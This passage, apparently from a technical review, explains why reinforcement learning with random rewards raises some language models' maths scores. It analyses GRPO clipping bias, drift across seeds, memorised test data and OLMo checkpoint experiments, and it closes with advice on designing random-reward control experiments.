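\nabla_\theta E[r] &= E\big[r\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] \\
&= E[r]\;E\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] \\
&= E[r]\;\nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = E[r]\;\nabla_\theta 1 = 0.
\end{aligned}$$

The first line is the standard policy gradient formula, where "policy" means the language model's distribution over responses. The second line uses independence, and the third uses the fact that the probabilities always add up to 1.

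If a model answers A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time, random rewards will go to A four times as often as to B. But the formula makes each push towards A only a quarter as strong as each push towards B (0.2 against 0.8), so the two effects cancel.

The argument works for coin flips, uniform random numbers or any other distribution, as long as each response gets a fresh draw. If the reward were a hash of the text, the same response would always get the same reward, and training could favour responses that hash to high numbers. Long responses rarely repeat word for word, so in practice hashed rewards would usually differ little from fresh draws.

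### PPO and GRPO

PPO has the language model write a batch of responses and compares each reward with the reward a second network predicted. The difference is the response's advantage. PPO then makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, often making several small updates with the same batch.

GRPO does without the second network. It samples a group of $G$ responses to one prompt and computes each advantage from the group's own rewards:

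$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s_r},$$

where $\bar r$ is the group's average reward and $s_r$ its standard deviation. If four coin flips give rewards of 1, 0, 1 and 0, the advantages are +1, −1, +1 and −1, whichever responses are correct.

Shao and colleagues point out that subtracting the average reward makes training penalise correct answers as often as it reinforces them. The 21-point gain therefore cannot be explained by random rewards reinforcing the correct answers that the language model already gave about half the time.

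### Drift in a single run

An expected update of zero does not keep a single run in place. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, calculate what remains. Let $\hat g$ be the gradient from one group of responses. With fair coin flips,

$$E[\hat g] = 0, \qquad \mathrm{Cov}(\hat g) = \frac{1 - 2^{1-G}}{G}\,F,$$

where $F$ describes how much $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ varies among the responses that the model writes to that prompt. With groups of four, one group in eight has four equal rewards and produces no update. The other groups push the model in a random direction.

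The run is therefore a random walk. If the steps were independent and equally long, 500 of them would typically take the model about 22 step lengths from its starting point. The direction of each step is random but depends on the prompts, because $F$ depends on what the model writes. Training on mathematics questions mostly disturbs the model's behaviour on such questions.

Average performance can also change even though the average gradient is zero. Suppose a model uses a good method 20% of the time, and a random step moves the log-odds of using it up or down by 1. The share becomes 40% or 8%, which averages 24%. The noise helps on average because there is more room above 20% than below it. If the model already used the method 80% of the time, the same noise would lower the average share.

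Drift slows when one response comes to dominate. If all the responses in a group are identical, their advantages add up to zero, so the update is zero. A model that has drifted into responding almost always the same way, good or bad, may therefore keep doing so for a long time.

### What clipping can add

When PPO or GRPO takes several steps with the same batch, the model moves away from the version that wrote the responses. Clipping limits how far each token, a word or piece of a word, can profitably move. Let $\rho$ be the token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the response. The algorithm maximises

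$$\min\{\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\},$$

where the clip function replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest limit. With the common choice of $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a token with a positive advantage gets no further push once its probability has risen by 20%, and a token with a negative advantage gets none once its probability has fallen by 20%.

These limits affect common and rare tokens differently. A token with probability 0.85 has a ceiling of 1.02, which it can never reach, and a floor of 0.68. A token with probability 0.02 has a ceiling of 0.024 and a floor of 0.016. Random rewards push each token up and down equally often, but the limits restrict only the downward pushes on the common token. Over many updates, that would tend to make likely responses more likely.

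Clipping has no effect on the first step with a batch because every ratio is 1, so an implementation that takes only one step per batch should avoid this bias.

### Large gains in one family of models

Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a language model specialised in mathematics, with GRPO. Before training, it solved 49.4% of MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. They tried five rewards, each returning 1 or 0.

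| Reward | Returns 1 when the response | Gain on MATH-500, points |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | has the right answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | matches the untrained model's most common answer out of 64 | 27.1 |
| Incorrect answer | matches a wrong majority answer | 24.1 |
| Random | wins a coin flip | 21.4 |
| Format | puts an answer in the requested box | 13.8 |

Accuracy still rose by 15 to 20 points when the chance of a reward was 0.7, 0.3 or 0.001 instead of 0.5, though at different speeds. At 0.001, even a group of 16 responses would contain a reward only 1.6% of the time. When the chance was 0, all the advantages were 0 and accuracy did not change.

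Models from two other families, Llama 3 and OLMo 2, gained little from random rewards or got worse. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B improved, but more slowly than the larger Qwen2.5-Math model.

The results also depended on the test. On the 2024 edition of AIME, a competition for strong secondary-school students, random rewards raised the 7B model's accuracy by 10.2 points and correct rewards raised it by 15.3. On the 2025 edition, whose questions were written after the models' training data ended, correct rewards clearly did better than the others, which changed accuracy by −0.4 to +4.5 points. Each edition has 30 questions, so a change of 4.5 points is little more than one question.

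Part of the gain came from the model's existing habit of writing Python code in its solutions. Before training, it did so in 65.0% of them, although it could not run the code and had to guess the output. It was right in 60.9% of the solutions with code and 28.0% of the rest. Training with random rewards raised the share with code to as much as 95.6%. If the additional code solutions were as accurate as the earlier ones, this increase would add about 10 percentage points to the model's accuracy, roughly half the gain. Shao and colleagues suggest that other changes, such as less repetition, also contributed.

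Forcing the untrained model to begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy by 15.0 points without any reward. The same opening lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%, so more code helps only a model that is good at solving problems with code.

### Evidence for and against clipping

The code habit explains what changed, but not why random rewards strengthened it. The 2025 version of *Spurious Rewards* proposed clipping as the cause but left the exact mechanism open. The abstract of Shao and colleagues' February 2026 revision more firmly attributes the gains to clipping that amplifies likely behaviour.

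Their main evidence is an experiment that removed clipping in three ways, either by switching it off or by changing the batch sizes so it could never take effect. Random rewards increased the use of code and raised accuracy by about 21 points with clipping, but produced no reliable improvement in 650 steps without it. However, runs without clipping varied greatly with the random seed, which determines the coin flips and sampled responses, and some improved substantially.

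Oertell, Zhan and colleagues tested the idea by comparing algorithms. RLoo, which subtracts the average reward of the other responses in the group, gives an unbiased estimate of the policy gradient. REBEL approximates a related update by regression. With random rewards, both left the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B roughly unchanged. PPO and GRPO changed it considerably, in either direction. GRPO raised accuracy with one seed and lowered it with another.

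The researchers also trained on a two-armed bandit, a choice between two options with the same average payoff, to remove language from the problem. REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient algorithm, did not systematically favour either option, while GRPO came to favour whichever option had been more likely at the start. This is good evidence that GRPO can have the bias that Shao and colleagues describe. It is weaker evidence that the bias caused the gains in mathematics, because accuracy rose with one seed and fell with another, which looks more like drift than the effect of a steady bias towards the same habits.

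Oertell and colleagues blame shortcuts such as clipping and normalisation. The proof by Mao and colleagues covers division by the group's standard deviation, so it rules out normalisation as a source of gradient bias with one step per batch.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) derives an upper limit on how much clipping can change an update and concludes that the effect is too small to act as a learning signal. The limit alone does not settle this, because a constant bias accumulates faster than noise. Over 300 steps, a constant bias adds up to 300 times its size, while independent random changes typically add up to about 17 times theirs. A bias 6% as large as the noise would therefore move the model about as far.

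Measurements from OLMo models show more decisively that a single run can improve greatly without clipping. In one set of 55 runs, Mao and colleagues found that every token's ratio stayed between 0.8 and 1.2 at every step, so clipping never took effect. Yet 5 of the 15 random-reward runs with groups of four gained more than 10 points, and one went from 16.0% to 85.5%. Clipping may still make such gains more common or longer-lasting, which would fit the Qwen results.

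### Test questions seen in pretraining

MATH-500 is older than Qwen2.5-Math, and the model's training data seems to include much of it. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on noisy rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.60% of the problems from the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.80% for Llama 3.1 8B. If the Qwen model has also memorised answers, training could raise its score by making it recall them more often.

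This explanation fits the small gains on AIME 2025. It also fits the results of *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2026). As Mao and colleagues summarise that paper, Qwen2.5 made sustained gains on freshly generated arithmetic when trained with correct rewards, but not with random or incorrect ones.

Memorisation cannot be the whole explanation. The coin flips do not depend on which answers the model remembers or which are correct, so something else, such as clipping or drift, has to move the model towards recall. Mao and colleagues also obtained large gains in some runs on problems they had generated themselves, where the model could not have memorised the answers. It had probably learned the method from similar problems, though, since OLMo 2's later training data included grade-school mathematics.

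### Whether stronger models gain more

Chen and colleagues report gains from random rewards in the Llama and QwQ families as well as in Qwen-Math, and attribute them to the strength of the starting model. A more accurate model writes fewer wrong responses, so random rewards go to fewer of them. For 16 responses, a coin flip rewards four wrong ones on average when half of the 16 are right, but fewer than one when 90% are right.

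Their models included distilled versions, which had been trained on another model's outputs. This may be one reason they found gains in the Llama family, where Shao and colleagues mostly found none.

Strong models write more correct responses, so random rewards reinforce more of them. This better explains why strong models suffer less than why they improve, because more correct responses also go unrewarded, and the expected gradient is zero at any level of accuracy. Testing whether the starting model matters beyond the responses it writes requires training two models on the same responses.

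### The same responses and rewards for two checkpoints

Mao and colleagues trained two checkpoints, or saved copies, of OLMo-2-7B on random rewards. One came from the end of pretraining, after 3,896 billion tokens of mostly web text. The other came from 5 billion tokens into mid-training, a later stage with more selective data.

Each of the two checkpoints wrote four responses to each of 500 arithmetic word problems. The experimenters then trained both checkpoints on both sets of responses without clipping, using the same coin flips and the same initial values for the trainable weights. They repeated this 16 times, for 64 runs in all, and tested every run on 200 other problems.

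| Responses written by | Checkpoint trained | Accuracy before | Mean gain, points | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Pretraining | 2.5% | +0.6 | 9.5% |
| Pretraining | Mid-training | 13.5% | +4.5 | 80.0% |
| Mid-training | Pretraining | 2.5% | +2.9 | 14.0% |
| Mid-training | Mid-training | 13.5% | +13.7 | 57.0% |

The mid-training checkpoint had the larger mean gain with either set of responses. Training rewarded the same wrong answers for both checkpoints, so the difference must come from the checkpoints themselves.

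The run that reached 80.0% was not typical. Without it, the mean gain in its row would be 0.4 points instead of 4.5, and the median run ended at 11.5%, below where it started. Only one of six planned statistical tests remained significant after correction for multiple testing. It showed that the mid-training checkpoint's accuracy changed more, in either direction, than the pretraining checkpoint's when both trained on the pretraining checkpoint's responses. The evidence that it improved more is weaker.

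The scoring rule also affects the result. Some models answer the question and then invent another one, and the main rule could pick up a number from the invented part. When Mao and colleagues ignored everything after a new question began, the pretraining checkpoint started at 41.5% and the mid-training one at 14.5%, the reverse of the original order. After training, the pretraining checkpoint's average fell to 28.8% or 21.2%, depending on the responses, while the mid-training checkpoint's rose to about 39%. They had not validated this rule, but the results under it are hard to reconcile with the idea that stronger models gain more, since the checkpoint that started out more accurate got worse and the other improved.

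### Random tokens with a mathematics instruction

In another experiment, Mao and colleagues started from a checkpoint 50 billion tokens into mid-training and replaced the training questions with random tokens. One version kept the instruction to solve the mathematics problem, show the reasoning and give the answer in a set format, while the other used random tokens for the whole prompt. They ran each version with 32 seeds and tested the trained models on real problems.

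| Training prompt | Mean final accuracy | Range | Runs gaining over 10 points | Runs ending at 5% or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction and random tokens | 17.5% | 0% to 68.5% | 4 of 32 | 8 of 32 |
| Random tokens only | 20.4% | 14.5% to 23.0% | 0 of 32 | 0 of 32 |

The checkpoint started at 20.5%, so keeping the instruction lowered accuracy on average. It clearly increased the size of the changes, which averaged 12.6 points with the instruction and 1.1 without it.

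Drift would produce this result. The trainable weights moved about as far in both versions, but the instruction made the model attempt mathematics, so the random updates disturbed its mathematical behaviour rather than the other behaviour they disturbed without the instruction. The two versions also used different random strings, and the second excluded digits and words such as "answer", so the instruction may not explain the whole difference.

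Qwen2.5-7B, the general-purpose model, showed a similar pattern with eight seeds per version. With the instruction, its runs ended between 0% and 91.5% and gained 6.6 points on average; without it, they ended between 43% and 51%. One Llama 3.1 8B run reached 64.0% with the instruction, but the model lost 8.9 points on average.

### Three stages, and the best run in each

In their largest experiment, Mao and colleagues trained each of 37 checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B for 500 steps on arithmetic problems, with four seeds for correct rewards and eight for random ones. They call the early checkpoints dormant because neither reward helped. Later in pretraining the model became "receptive", because correct rewards helped a great deal and random ones very little. In mid-training it became "autodidactic", or self-taught, because random rewards could also produce large gains.

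| Checkpoint | Accuracy before | Mean gain, correct rewards | Mean gain, random rewards | Best final accuracy, random rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34 billion tokens | 0.5% | +0.4 | +0.5 | 2.0% |
| End of pretraining | 2.5% | +79.5 | +4.3 | 13.0% |
| 5 billion tokens into mid-training | 13.5% | +85.9 | +26.8 | 77.5% |
| 50 billion tokens into mid-training | 20.5% | +78.9 | −6.7 | 23.5% |

The third row shows the most favourable of the 12 mid-training checkpoints. Averaged over all 12, random rewards raised accuracy by only 3.7 points, compared with 76 points for correct rewards. Of the 96 random-reward runs, 56 ended below their starting accuracy. But the best of the eight runs at each checkpoint gained 37.5 points on average, about ten times the mean gain. A graph of only the best runs would therefore make random rewards appear to teach the model arithmetic.

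Choosing the best run also reintroduces information about correctness, because the experimenter needs the right answers to identify it. This is best-of-N selection applied to whole training runs. Comparing best runs also favours random rewards, which had eight attempts at each checkpoint while correct rewards had four.

Stopping training at the right moment would have a similar effect. Of the 96 mid-training runs with random rewards, 35 reached 50% accuracy at one of the scheduled tests, but only 15 still had at least 50% at the end. In a separate experiment, a run trained on correct rewards for 50 steps and then random rewards for 450 reached 90.5% at step 100 and finished at 3.0%.

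Some of the gains also reflect how the models presented their answers. All 15 runs that finished at or above 50% scored below 50% under a stricter rule that required the answer on a line in the requested format, and 11 of them scored 0%. The models were giving the right number more often, but not in the format the prompt asked for.

The averages support a more limited version of the three stages. At some point in its development, the model's arithmetic became much easier to disturb, and some of those disturbances improved it a lot. OLMo-3-7B developed similarly, with a mean gain of 17.7 points late in mid-training. None of the four SmolLM2 checkpoints gained more than 10 points in any random-reward run.

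### What a random-reward arm needs

To show that a reward is informative, an experimenter can train a second copy of the language model on random rewards. A single random-reward run is nearly useless for this because final accuracy can vary widely between seeds. In the OLMo runs that started 5 billion tokens into mid-training, it had a standard deviation of 33 points across seeds, so the mean of eight seeds had a standard error of about 12. Reducing that to 5 would take about 44 seeds. Models that drift less need fewer, but the experimenter has to run several seeds to learn how much a model drifts. The experimenter should report the mean and spread at a stopping point chosen in advance.

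The experiment also needs several model families. Shao and colleagues retested two published methods that use very little supervision. One rewards agreement with the model's own majority answer, and the other trains on a single example. Both worked well on Qwen models and usually failed on others. The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends testing on diverse model families and using random or otherwise uninformative rewards as controls.

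The test questions should be newer than the model or freshly generated. Even then, a second scoring rule is worth adding, because a model can raise its score by changing how it presents its answers.

Finally, the experimenter should compare both arms with the untrained starting model. At the OLMo checkpoint 13 billion tokens into mid-training, correct rewards raised mean accuracy by 80.4 points and random rewards lowered it by 11.8, so the 92.1-point gap between the arms overstates the gain from correct rewards. Comparing correct rewards only with the untrained model can also mislead. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, that comparison shows a gain of 29.1 points, but random rewards, which carry no information about correctness, produced a gain of 21.4.

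The untrained model used as the control should also have the best prompt that the experimenter can find without using the test questions. If a poor prompt makes its starting score too low, training can appear to teach a skill when it has only corrected the format. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a companion post to the Qwen study, reports that an irrelevant prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 19.4 points without training, almost as much as random rewards did. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting accuracies in several reinforcement-learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official or standardised results and found discrepancies.

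Shuffling a trained reward model's scores is a better control than replacing them with coin flips. The experimenter scores each group of responses as usual, then randomly reassigns the scores within the group. The rewards keep their range and spread, but a response's score no longer depends on its content. The expected gradient from one step is zero, as it is with coin flips.
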